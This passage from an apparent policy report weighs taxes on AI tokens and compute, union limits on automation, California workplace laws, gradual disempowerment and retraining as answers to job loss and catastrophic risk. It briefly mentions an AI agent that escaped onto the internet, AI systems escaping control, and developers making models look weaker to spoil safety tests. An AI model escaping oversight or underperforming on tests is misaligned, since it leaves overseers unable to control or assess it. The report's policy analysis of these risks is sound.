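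Casar would tax both tokens and the computing power that companies use to train and run models, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by counting tokens differently. AI providers would pay it, at a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. He argues that the tax code rewards automation, because an employer who replaces a worker with AI stops paying payroll tax on that worker. Unlike an ordinary corporate tax, a tax on use would also raise money before AI companies make a profit.

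He expects critics to object that the tax would slow AI adoption, but calls the slowdown "a feature as much as a bug," since it gives workers more time to adapt. The government would adjust the rate so that public jobs appeared as fast as AI eliminated private ones. His precedent is the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephones for poor households through a charge on phone companies, adjusted every quarter.

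The aims of raising money and reducing AI use conflict to some extent, because the government collects nothing on a task that stays with a person. The conflict need not be serious, as cigarette taxes both raise money and reduce smoking. It becomes serious if the government keeps raising the rate to pay for more jobs and buyers find ways to avoid the tax.

### How high the rate can go

Suppose an AI model does a task for $10 and a person does it for $40. A tax on the model would have to exceed 300 percent to make the person cheaper. But if the employer could also run an untaxed open-weight model on its own machines for $15, including hardware and electricity, any tax above 50 percent would make the open-weight model the cheapest choice.

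| Tax rate | Price of the taxed model | Cheapest choice | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 | Taxed model | $1 |
| 40% | $14 | Taxed model | $4 |
| 100% | $20 | Open-weight model | $0 |
| 350% | $45 | Open-weight model | $0 |

No tax rate would save the job in this example. The government can collect at most just under $5 per task, so it would need the tax from more than eight automated tasks to pay a person $40 for similar work. Casar's tax would also collect money from AI that replaces nobody, but the example suggests that the revenue still could not replace lost jobs one for one.

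Most actual proposals are for rates far below 50 percent. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the head of the search company DuckDuckGo, says the company would support a 10 percent surcharge. He would put the money in a protected fund for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it. He chose 10 percent because it roughly matches what he says employers pay in payroll taxes. But the same rate produces a smaller tax on the AI because the AI costs less. If the person's $40 includes a 10 percent payroll tax, the employer pays about $3.60 in tax on the person and $1 on the AI, and the AI is still $29 cheaper.

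A small tax can matter where the costs of AI and human work are closer. If AI costs $36 for a task and a person $40, a 12 percent tax keeps the person in work until AI gets cheaper. Suppose the price of doing any given task with AI halves every year. A 10 percent tax then delays the switch to AI by about seven weeks, a 50 percent tax by seven months and a 300 percent tax by two years. However, a constant rate delays every switch by the same amount, so after an initial pause people lose their jobs as fast as they would have without the tax. To slow displacement, the government would have to keep raising the rate, and the untaxed model limits how high the rate can go.

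The government could raise this limit by taxing open-weight models too when a cloud company runs them for customers. The tax would then miss only firms that run models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding these firms through a register of advanced chips or features in the chips that report how firms use them. Neither exists on the scale a tax would need. Large companies can most easily afford their own machines, so the higher rate Casar wants for them would fall on the customers best able to avoid it.

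Pushing users toward open-weight models also increases catastrophic risk. A provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody does this for a model running on a private machine. An insurer that moves its claims processing in-house poses little danger itself, but its money would help pay for stronger open-weight models that others could misuse.

### The case against taxing compute

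The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation opposes taxing compute at all in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. Governments tax cigarettes heavily because they want people to smoke less, but computing "is not a vice." AI helps with medical research, translation and engineering, and a compute tax would make these more expensive as well as the automation of office work. The article quotes Korinek and Lockwood, who compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, since it could slow the growth that pays for public programs.

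If AI shrinks the number of people paying income and payroll taxes, Reason Foundation would look first at consumption taxes, including a tax on AI services that falls only on the final user, or at changes to how governments tax profits. It considers even these premature because AI replaces some workers and helps others, and nobody can predict the balance well enough to rewrite the tax code.

This is a strong objection to a high flat tax on all AI use. It is weaker against a 10 percent rate, which would probably do little harm for the same reason that it would protect few jobs. Reason Foundation says that the costs of reducing AI use would far exceed the benefits, but it doesn't estimate either. Higher total output also doesn't help a clerk who gets none of it. And steel posed no risk of catastrophe, so the comparison doesn't show whether reducing that risk would justify slowing AI progress.

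### What a tax on sales does to research

A developer doesn't buy tokens from itself, so a tax on sales doesn't cover the models it uses for its own research. In some ways the tax makes that research more attractive. The company in the earlier example has 100 units of compute, 40 for research and 60 for customers. If it passes on all of a 10 percent tax and customers keep spending the same total, they get about 9 percent less use for their money, which frees about 5.5 units. If the company gives those units to its researchers, research compute rises by about 14 percent.

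The company also keeps 9 percent less of what customers spend, and it needs that money for new chips. Over several years, this should slow research as well as sales. felipecalerof acknowledges the effect but doesn't want to rely on it, because it controls progress only indirectly. A developer funded by investors may hardly notice the loss, at least until they lower their expectations. So a sales tax might speed up dangerous research for a year or two and slow it later, but nobody has measured either effect.

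A law could deal with part of the problem by treating internal use as a sale. The developer would owe tax on the tokens its own staff and AI agents use, valued at the price customers pay. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude leads about a quarter of research and development work, the tax could be large. But felipecalerof notes that research that speeds up AI may be the use companies will pay the most for, so a tax would price out other uses first.

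The tax could also make governments need their citizens less. Irwin and colleagues worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because the state no longer depends on their work. They compare it to countries that live on oil revenue and neglect their people. A token tax might hasten this, since it gives the government income that doesn't depend on anyone having a job. They propose passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to share the proceeds.

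### Taxing the compute that trains a model

A tax on training compute targets catastrophic risk more directly. The EU's AI Act already uses the number of operations in training as a rough sign of how capable and risky a model is, so a tax office would have a definition to start from. Irwin and colleagues think such a tax may be easier to audit than a token tax and could work alongside one.

But the tax would have to be very high to change a developer's plans. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, takes roughly 28 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example. At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour, the compute costs about $56 million, and a 100 percent tax would add another $56 million. If the finished model then brought in $5 billion, the tax would equal about 1 percent of its sales, and the developer would probably train the model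 anyway.

The tax would do even less for workers. Training is a one-time cost, so taxing it would not make each additional token more expensive to produce, and the price employers pay would barely change. Higher training costs might even lead developers to try harder to sell their existing models before building new ones.

More efficient methods would also erode a tax on operations. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer that finds a way to write the same website with half the operations. The tax falls by half, although the website displaces as much human work as before. They argue that a token tax would not fall, because the number of tokens stays the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the tax they propose is a percentage of the bill, so it would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to customers. In training, too, a developer that can build an equally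 dangerous model with half the operations pays half the operations tax.

A tax on final training runs alone would also miss most research compute, which felipecalerof would tax and cap as a whole.

### A tax that rises with capability

To address job loss, felipecalerof recommends taxing AI deployment at a rate that rises with the model's capability. A flat tax would apply the same rate to a tool that helps a nurse write notes and an agent that does a clerk's whole job. The capability-based tax is meant to slow deployment of the agent without affecting the nurse's tool.

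This only works if stronger models replace workers more than they assist them, which they plausibly do. A weak model can draft a letter, but somebody has to check it and deal with the customer. A model that can handle the entire case leaves that person with nothing to do. felipecalerof treats this as an assumption to test, because automation can also create new tasks for people. If job loss depended on how much firms use AI, whatever its capability, a flat tax would be better. If even very capable models replaced few workers, there would be no reason for the tax.

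GPT-6.1 Sol is some evidence against the assumption that more capable models replace more workers, because a cheap model can be good enough for routine office work. Under a tax that rises with capability, a call center could replace its staff with a mid-range model and pay a lower rate than an engineer who uses a stronger model to help her check a bridge design.

Capability is also hard to measure. felipecalerof mentions the compute a model uses per query as one imperfect option. Test scores would be more direct, but a developer could then lower its tax by making its model look weaker than it is. If the government used the same scores to decide whether a model was dangerous, the tax would give developers a reason to spoil the safety tests.

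Still, this tax comes closer than the others to serving both aims. It reduces sales of the strongest models in particular, and therefore the reward for building them. It might also be harder to avoid by switching to an untaxed open-weight model, since an employer can switch only if such a model can do the work. The government therefore has more room to tax abilities that no open-weight model has yet, but only until open-weight developers catch up. Developers would also still owe nothing on models they kept for internal use.

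### What economic models say about taxing automation

Economists have developed several arguments for taxing automation to help workers, mostly with industrial robots in mind. These arguments support very different taxes.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, divide workers into those with routine jobs, whom robots replace, and those with non-routine jobs, whom robots make more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but sees only what people earn. If it is generous to low earners, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to get the same help. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which reduces the incentive to cut hours and lets the government do more for routine workers. Older workers can't change occupation, but young people choose theirs, and the government wants them to learn skills that robots don't replace. The tax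 should therefore end when today's routine workers retire.

Bill Gates wanted a robot tax partly to replace lost tax revenue, but in this model automation increases total revenue. The model also fits AI imperfectly, because AI may replace well-paid programmers as well as clerks, and a tax that protects high earners does little to reduce inequality.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) starts from the same limit on what governments can see but assumes less about how production works. It derives the tax from estimates of how robots have changed wages at different income levels. In this model, the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less. Werning told Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

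*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to tax automation even if the government doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers lose income at once and expect to earn more after finding new jobs, but they can't borrow enough to get by until then. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The best tax slows automation so that half of it happens in 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent. Giving displaced workers the same benefit in cash would cost about $20,000 per worker.

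Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, look at what layoffs do to other firms. Workers are also customers. When a firm replaces one with AI, it keeps the whole saving, but the lost spending is divided among all the firms in the market. Every firm therefore automates more than would be best even for the owners of all the firms together. The tax that corrects this, for each automated task, is

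τ = λ(1 − η)w × (1 − 1/N)

where w is the wage for the task, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's products, η is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace, and N is the number of competing firms. Take a wage of $40, with λ at 0.5 and η at 0.3, values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use as an illustration. Each automated task then costs the sector $14 in sales. With seven firms, the one that automates bears $2 of this and its rivals bear $12, so the tax is $12. With a very large number of firms, it approaches $14, or 35 percent of the wage.

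The table gives the size and duration of each tax. The rates for Guerreiro and colleagues come from the December 2020 draft of their paper, and those for Costinot and Werning come from Dizikes's account of their published paper.

| Model | Best tax | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 5.1% on robots in the decade from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038 | Zero once today's routine workers retire |
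| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value | No fixed end; may fall as robots spread |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5% on investment in automation, rising to 7% over a decade | Close to zero by year 25 |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | About 35% of the wage per automated task, with the illustrative values and many firms | As long as displaced workers' lost pay isn't fully replaced |

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of the worker's wage and the other is a share of the AI's price. In the $10 task example, a tax of 35 percent of a $40 wage is $14, or 140 percent of the AI's price, far above the 50 percent at which employers switch to the open-weight model. The tax also depends heavily on λ. Few workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products, so a λ of 0.5 makes sense only if the "sector" is a large part of the economy. If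 λ were 0.05, the tax would be $1.40.

The smaller taxes could stay below the open-weight limit, but they were calculated for slow change. Beraja and Zorzi matched their model to American wages since 1980, and a 7 percent tax matters more when automation takes decades than when the cost of AI halves every year. Even for robots, the estimates depend on the method. In an April 2022 draft, Costinot and Werning put the best robot tax at 3.78 to 6.42 percent, well above the published range. The case for a temporary tax seems stronger than the case for any particular rate. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), Lehr and Restrepo also conclude that temporary taxes on new technology help when workers need time to adjust.

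Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits would not slow automation at all. If the state takes a third of every firm's profit, the plan that earned the most before tax still earns the most afterwards. This counts against The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs*, which proposes an extra tax on AI companies' profits to make them bear the cost of lost jobs, as a pollution tax makes a factory bear the cost of its smoke. A pollution tax works because the factory pays for each ton it emits, but a profit tax doesn't charge companies for each job lost. It could still raise money for people who lose their jobs.

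A tax to reduce catastrophic risk would probably need a different schedule. The economists' taxes on automation mostly fade as workers retire or find other jobs, while a tax meant to slow the development of dangerous models would have to rise as models became more capable. It could fall later only if people had good reason to think the danger had passed, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

### Records that both taxes need

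Whatever the tax rates, a government needs to know who uses compute and what for. Cloud companies' logs would help a tax office count tokens, and safety inspectors could use the same logs to see which customers are running large training jobs. A chip register would help to find both employers that run their own models to avoid tax and developers that train models in secret. If internal use were taxable, tax returns would also show how heavily developers use AI in their own research, which safety inspectors need to know.

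The inspector would need some of this information much sooner than the tax office would. Quarterly returns are frequent enough for collecting a tax, but the agent that got onto the internet at OpenAI in September ran for only a few hours. American law also generally keeps tax returns confidential, even from other parts of the government, so Congress would have to allow the two offices to share them.

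A token tax and a cap on research compute might make each other easier to enforce. A cap gives a developer a reason to pass off research as customer use, while a token tax gives it a reason to underreport customer use. If both applied, every hour of research disguised as sales would add to the developer's tax bill. The penalty would be small at a rate of 10 percent, and it would disappear under the exemption Irwin and colleagues propose, because the developer could claim that the invented customers were businesses.

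## Workplace limits on automation

An employer can avoid a tax on AI use by running an open-weight model on its own machines. A workplace limit is harder to avoid, because it applies to the job regardless of which software the employer uses or how little it costs. American unions have won two such limits in contracts, California passed another in September 2026, and a nurses' union wants a stronger one.

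### What the writers' contract makes studios pay

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of film and television writers, went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI. In the contract that ended the strike, the studios agreed that an AI system is not a "writer" and that the text it produces is not "literary material" (WGA, 2023).

These definitions affect pay because a studio pays less for a rewrite than for a new screenplay. Without them, a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor draft and hire a person to fix it at the lower rate. Under the contract, the studio must tell the writer that the draft came from AI. It must also pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts with no material. If a new screenplay cost $100,000 and a rewrite $35,000, this rule would prevent the studio from saving $65,000 by using an AI draft.

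Writers may use AI if the studio consents. The studio can't make them write with a program like ChatGPT, but it can require them to use a plagiarism checker.

Nothing in the AI article requires a studio to hire anyone or stops it from filming an AI script that no person has edited, though it might struggle to copyright the result. The definition of a writer matters more where another rule requires a set number of writers, because the studio can't fill those posts with software. Under the 2026 contract, summarized by WGA (2026), more shows must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who runs the series.

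The 2026 contract keeps the AI terms until May 2030. The contract summary also reports that writing jobs have declined because the industry has shrunk. It doesn't attribute the decline to AI, so this isn't evidence that the terms failed, but a rule about pay per script can't stop the number of scripts from falling. It is hard to say how many jobs the terms have preserved, because nobody can observe the AI drafts that studios would otherwise have commissioned.

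The union has also tried to influence the training of AI models. Studios must now notify it if they license writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system, and it can ask to discuss payment, but the summary lists no right to refuse. In October 2026, its western branch joined court briefs supporting the New York Times in a copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A victory could make training data more expensive, but it would do little about catastrophic risk, because models don't learn to attack computer networks from scripts.

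### What the dockworkers' contract forbids

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have a much stricter limit on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), has a contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), that runs until September 30, 2030. The contract covers 24,000 people who handle containers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

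USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and container equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction." It also bans remote operation of the cranes that lift containers off ships. An employer that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it and agree on staffing. The two sides have 120 days to negotiate locally, and then a joint committee has 30 days to settle any remaining dispute. If it fails, the dispute goes within another 30 days to an arbitrator, who must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

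The union can therefore delay a machine for about seven months plus the length of the hearing, but it cannot block it permanently, because the arbitrator's decision binds both sides. If an audit finds that an employer has broken the rules, the employer pays $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work.

Employers can still automate in part. They may remotely run the cranes that stack containers in the yard, with at least one operator per machine while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks. The ILA's leader claimed "full protections against automation," according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. But the union had earlier rejected even semi-automation, so the contract is more of a compromise than he suggested.

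Some evidence suggests that contract terms affect how much ports automate. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that autonomous trucks and cranes have replaced all human operators at the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, and that the ILA's terms prevent this on the other coasts. The West Coast contract, as quoted by the employers' association PMA, forbids the union to interfere with the use of "labor-saving devices." The coasts differ in other ways, so the contracts may not explain the whole gap. The ILA's earlier contract required the union's permission for automation but didn't prevent it. The Government Accountability Office found in March 2024 that all ten of the largest US container ports used some automation, according to California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement*.

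The dockworkers also have an old version of a tax that rises with capability. Shipping containers reduced the need for dock labor, and in 1960 arbitrators ordered employers to pay into a fund for each ton of cargo in containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ones and $1 on ships mostly fitted for containers. Employers still pay this royalty and two later ones, but the top rate of the original is still $1, so inflation has removed most of its value. A token tax set as a fixed sum would also lose value to inflation.

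### What California's law leaves to the employer

California's No Robo Bosses Act covers nearly every kind of public and private employee. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, starting July 1, 2027. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must disregard the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data used.

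California's law does very little about displacement. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), a Californian can still lose a job to AI, but a human has to make the decision. A manager who decides for herself to replace 30 claims clerks with a model complies with the law. The law protects people from mistakes by software that scores their work, which is worth having but is a different harm from displacement.

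Even that protection could become a formality. The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used, and the law doesn't define "primarily relies," as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review took $100 of a manager's time and the state caught one skipped review in ten, the expected penalty would be $50, half the cost of the review. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, and an employer that used such a system must prove it followed the rules. But earlier drafts, tracked in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would also have let workers sue.

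The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He also signed a companion law, SB 951, which requires California employers from January 2027 to state in mass-layoff notices when AI or other automation is the main cause, and which job functions it is taking over. These notices will give the state a limited version of the count that Hawley and Warner want nationally.

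### The nurses' demand for a veto

National Nurses United, which supports the federal data center freeze, wants nurses to have a veto over technology in patient care. California's AB 1979 is a weaker protection. The law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026).

Suppose a hospital buys a system that recommends when to send patients home. Under a rule like AB 1979, the hospital can install the system, and a professional can overrule it for a particular patient. A professional who overrules it ten times a day may have to explain herself to a manager who bought the system to free up beds. If the nurses had a veto, they could reject the system in a single collective decision. But they could also reject a system that detects infections early, and a union with members' jobs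 at stake isn't a neutral judge of whether to use it. The ports' procedure, which sends the dispute to an arbitrator when the two sides can't agree, would give nurses real influence without letting them block a useful tool indefinitely.

### What a required human can prevent

None of these limits would stop a developer from training a dangerous model. Each applies to one occupation or one kind of decision, and only after the model exists. They also would not restrain someone who stole the model or an AI system that had escaped.

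But workplace limits on automation may make a failure less damaging. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is worse if some sectors can't return to the old technology. If an attack disables a port's software, the port can keep some cargo moving if it still has crane operators and cranes with manual controls. The same applies to hospitals, power grids and water systems. A government can also more easily order the shutdown of a misbehaving model if essential services can run without it.

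Requiring a person to approve each decision does less than requiring a person to do the work. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid makes 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and one engineer has to approve them all. She has less than a minute for each, and after months in which the system was nearly always right, she will probably approve a dangerous one too. To be useful, an approval rule has to limit how many decisions one person approves. The port contract does this in part by requiring one operator per machine.

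States may also be unable to apply these rules where they would matter most. California's law exempts systems that an employer needs to meet federal defense or aircraft contracts. The exemption matters little in a law about firing people, but a state that tried to require human judgment in weapons systems would probably face the same federal objection.

### A limit on automating AI research

Automating AI research matters most to catastrophic risk because it could speed up the development of every later model. None of these contracts or laws limits it, but they suggest what such a limit might look like.

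| Existing rule | A version for AI research | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ports: no equipment "devoid of human interaction" | No research in which AI works with no person involved | One person could nominally supervise thousands of AI agents |
| Ports: notice and agreed staffing before new technology | Outside review before a new model joins the research | Rivals that don't wait gain ground |
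| California: a person corroborates the decision | A person checks AI findings against separate evidence before they shape a new model | People can't read as fast as AI writes |

The ban in the first row would not have affected Anthropic's research in the areas the company measured in August 2026, because Claude did none of that research entirely alone. A ban is much easier to pass before anyone depends on what it forbids. This ban would need a staffing rule, such as a maximum number of agents per researcher, to prevent purely nominal supervision.

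Waiting periods for AI are shorter than those at the ports. Even Amodei's proposed law would keep a new model out of research for at most 90 days, while the dockworkers can get seven months or more to argue about a crane.

Researchers are unlikely to bargain for such a limit the way dockworkers did. Automation threatens a crane operator's wage, while many AI researchers own shares that could become more valuable if research goes faster. Some want a slower pace, as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter showed, and for now their employers can't easily replace them. They will lose that bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research, so they have reason to demand a limit soon.

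A limit on automating AI research would directly protect only a few thousand well-paid jobs, but it could indirectly protect many more by delaying models that can do other people's work. It is the only workplace limit that would slow both job loss and the growth of catastrophic risk near their source. It would have to bind every frontier developer, which in practice would require a law and eventually a treaty.

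### How losing work could mean losing control

This report has so far treated job loss and catastrophe as separate harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that widespread job loss could itself lead to a catastrophe, without an AI system ever seizing power.

The argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence them deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest of their influence comes from being needed. About 60 percent of US national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate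 their subjects.

AI could remove the need for human workers. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that hand decisions to AI. As wages shrink, ordinary people can spend less, and the economy responds less to them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. These companies can also use their profits to oppose laws that would protect human work, so people who lose economic power lose political power too. In the end, people might be unable to change course, or even to secure land, energy and food.

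Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. In relative disempowerment, they live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer affect what the economy is for or how it changes.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. Income support would prevent that, but it wouldn't prevent relative disempowerment, because people can receive a generous monthly payment and still have no influence over whoever decides to pay it. Workers can reduce the government's tax revenue by stopping work, but if payment recipients protest, the government can save money by cutting their payments.

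On this view, some protections for work also protect against catastrophe. This is the closest AI policy comes to the CFC phase-out. But the view supports only some protections for work and concerns only one kind of catastrophe, since slowing office automation does nothing about an engineered pathogen, for example.

### Work that others need and work that a rule requires

The argument depends on people being needed, and a rule can keep someone in a job without making them needed. If a crane could run itself but a contract requires an operator in the cab, the operator's strike stops the port only because of the contract. Once the contract ends, the employer can do without the operator.

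The existing limits differ a lot in how dependent they keep employers on people. The ban on fully automated terminals keeps the ports physically dependent, because an employer that wanted to drop its operators in 2030 would first have to buy and install different equipment. California's law creates no such dependence. A company could switch off the human review the day the state repealed the law, and its system would work as before.

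The screenwriters' 2023 strike hurt the studios because they had no other source of scripts, so the writers could demand contract terms on AI. Both their contract and the dockworkers' expire in 2030, and each union will then have to bargain with whatever power it has left. If AI can write a usable screenplay by then, a strike will hurt the studios less. The limits on automation could therefore disappear when workers most need them, unless a law sets them instead.

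Workers gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse to work. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, yet those people had almost no political power. The right to strike and the freedom to organize may therefore matter more than any list of occupations protected from automation.

The jobs most worth protecting for this purpose may be in government. Kulveit and colleagues note that states rely on willing cooperation even to keep order and collect taxes. Soldiers, for example, sometimes refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd. Requiring people to fill most posts in the army, the police and the courts would save fewer jobs than limiting office automation, but it would protect an important check on power.

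### Spreading AI widely instead

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar diagnosis in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, and like Irwin and colleagues they compare income from AI with oil revenue. But they would put less effort into protecting jobs from automation and more into making sure that ordinary people have powerful AI of their own.

They recommend that developers and governments build defenses against AI catastrophes, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pathogens. They also recommend that companies build widely available AI that makes people more productive and is loyal to its user, and that countries strengthen democratic institutions before AI weakens citizens' bargaining power.

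The first recommendation is meant partly to remove the case for centralized control. If AI is too dangerous for the public, a government has good grounds to restrict it to one national project or a few licensed companies. Drago and Laine worry that whoever ran such a project would no longer need anyone else. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would have officials study options up to nationalization. If the government then chose nationalization, that situation could follow.

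Two fears of catastrophe conflict here. Capping the strongest models gives inspectors fewer to watch, but it also leaves fewer people in control of them. Spreading capable models widely prevents a monopoly while giving them to people who would misuse them. Drago and Laine's answer works only if the defenses are ready before the dangerous abilities spread. That seems optimistic, particularly for biological weapons, since a new pathogen can spread faster than a country can make and distribute a vaccine.

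AI built to help workers may not keep helping them. An accountant whose AI lets her handle twice as many clients is better off until the AI can handle the clients itself. Her employer then has as much reason to replace her as if the developer had built the AI to do so. Wide ownership of AI would help her only if she, rather than her employer, owned the system and kept the income from its work.

### Whether competition defeats the limits

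Competition is the most practical objection to protecting human work, and Kulveit and colleagues raise it themselves. They expect decision-makers who resist pressure to reduce human involvement to lose out to those who don't, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

The dockworkers' contract solves part of this problem. It covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a terminal in Savannah can't undercut one in New Jersey by automating fully. Ports also can't move, and a container bound for Atlanta has to land within reach of the city. But a shipper could send some cargo through the West Coast if the price difference were large enough.

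Most office work has neither advantage. An insurer required to keep its claims clerks would lose customers to an insurer in another state without that requirement. Even under a national law, industries that trade across borders would still face foreign competitors. AI research may be the hardest case, because a few months' lead is worth so much. Workplace limits can probably last longest in local services such as nursing, teaching and policing. Some of these are also jobs in which people can refuse a bad order, which helps the argument.

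*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If a pause or a political backlash interrupted that progress, people might have time to respond while they still had influence. The 2026 elections suggest that voters can act against an AI industry they dislike, at least over data centers, well before most of them have lost work to AI.

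### Whether power needs work at all

Pensioners are a problem for the argument that people lose political influence when they don't work. Most of them do no paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions because older people vote in large numbers. If retired people can live on transfers for decades and keep their influence, perhaps everyone could.

One reply is that pensioners live in societies that still depend on human work. Their children pay taxes and could strike, and a government that abolished elections to save money on pensions would lose the cooperation of workers it needs. Nobody has seen a country in which almost no one's work was needed. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that the influence people get from being needed is hard to recognize because it has never been absent.

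That reply is reasonable, but it leaves the frightening half of the argument without direct evidence. Pensioners at least show that votes, legal claims and organization can protect a large group long after it stops working. This favors directly protecting elections, courts and the right to organize, which would be valuable even if the theory is wrong. Preserving every job that AI could do would be far more expensive, and competition would make it much harder to sustain.

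## Retraining displaced workers

Retraining usually begins after a job is gone and prepares people for a different one, whereas workplace limits keep them in the jobs they have. Whether retraining affects catastrophic risk depends on what people train for, and one large new program trains them to build AI data centers.

### Meta's academy

In June 2026, Meta committed $115 million to the first year of a training program in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas. According to Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026), participants pay nothing, and every graduate gets a guaranteed job and a construction credential that other employers recognize. Meta's program page describes two four-week courses, one in core construction trades and one for fiber technicians, who install the cables that connect servers. Applicants need no experience.

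Contractors working on Meta's projects make the job offers, according to *Meta, ABC Form Partnership to Launch Academy to Train and Create Jobs* (2026), an announcement from Associated Builders and Contractors, the trade association that helps run the courses. The first class, of about 55 people, graduated in August. Meta has profiled two of them, a former data center custodian and a former retail salesman. Neither seems to have lost a job to AI, and the academy is open to anyone new to the trades.

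Current Affairs' *Meta’s Training Camp for Building Data Centers is an Anti-Union Scheme* argues against the program. Associated Builders and Contractors represents mostly non-union firms and has lobbied against prevailing-wage rules. Three of the four pilot states ban contracts that require workers to support a union. Union apprenticeships last four to six years, while the program lasts five weeks, including travel and onboarding. Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, said that five weeks would amount to an introduction. Andy O'Brien, his counterpart in southeast Louisiana, expects contractors to teach people one task and lay them off when it is done.

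Hager and O'Brien represent workers who compete with the academy's graduates, and a beginner can do some tasks safely under supervision. The worry about layoffs is harder to dismiss. ITPro's *Meta is launching a trades academy to bolster AI infrastructure build-outs* cites one Meta project that needs 1,800 workers to build and only 100 to run, and notes that Meta didn't disclose how many jobs it would offer or whether they would be short-term. Meta has since moved toward the unions. In August, it announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the federation to which both men's councils belong, to support skilled trades workers.

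Meta also needs these workers. Its president, Dina Powell McCormick, said in an interview that the company can't build its infrastructure without electricians and fiber technicians, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches $115M skilled trades academy with guaranteed jobs for graduates*. If she is right, the academy helps relieve a shortage that limits compute. Suppose a data center takes 1,800 workers two years to build. With only 1,500 workers, it would take almost 29 months, so adding 300 trainees would let it open nearly five months sooner.

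That example assumes that trainees work as fast as experienced builders and that chips and power arrive on time. A class of 55 has almost no effect on the national supply of compute, but Meta and its partners plan to train thousands. The program therefore works against a freeze on new data centers. Its graduates, like the construction unions, have a reason to oppose a freeze, which would make the job guarantee hard to keep.

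### Training people to use AI at work

AI companies also support teaching people to use AI in their jobs. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, a newsletter on work and education, reports that Google has endorsed eight bipartisan proposals on training and worker support, including one that would encourage AI skills through tax credits and public outreach, and that Anthropic has called for workforce training grants. These companies may sincerely want to help, but they also have a commercial interest because workers trained to use AI are better customers.

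Training workers to use AI can help an individual worker while reducing the number of jobs. Suppose an insurer has ten claims clerks and trains one to handle twice as many claims with AI. She is now the last person the insurer would lay off. Once all ten are trained, five can do the work, and the other five keep their jobs only if lower costs bring in enough new business.

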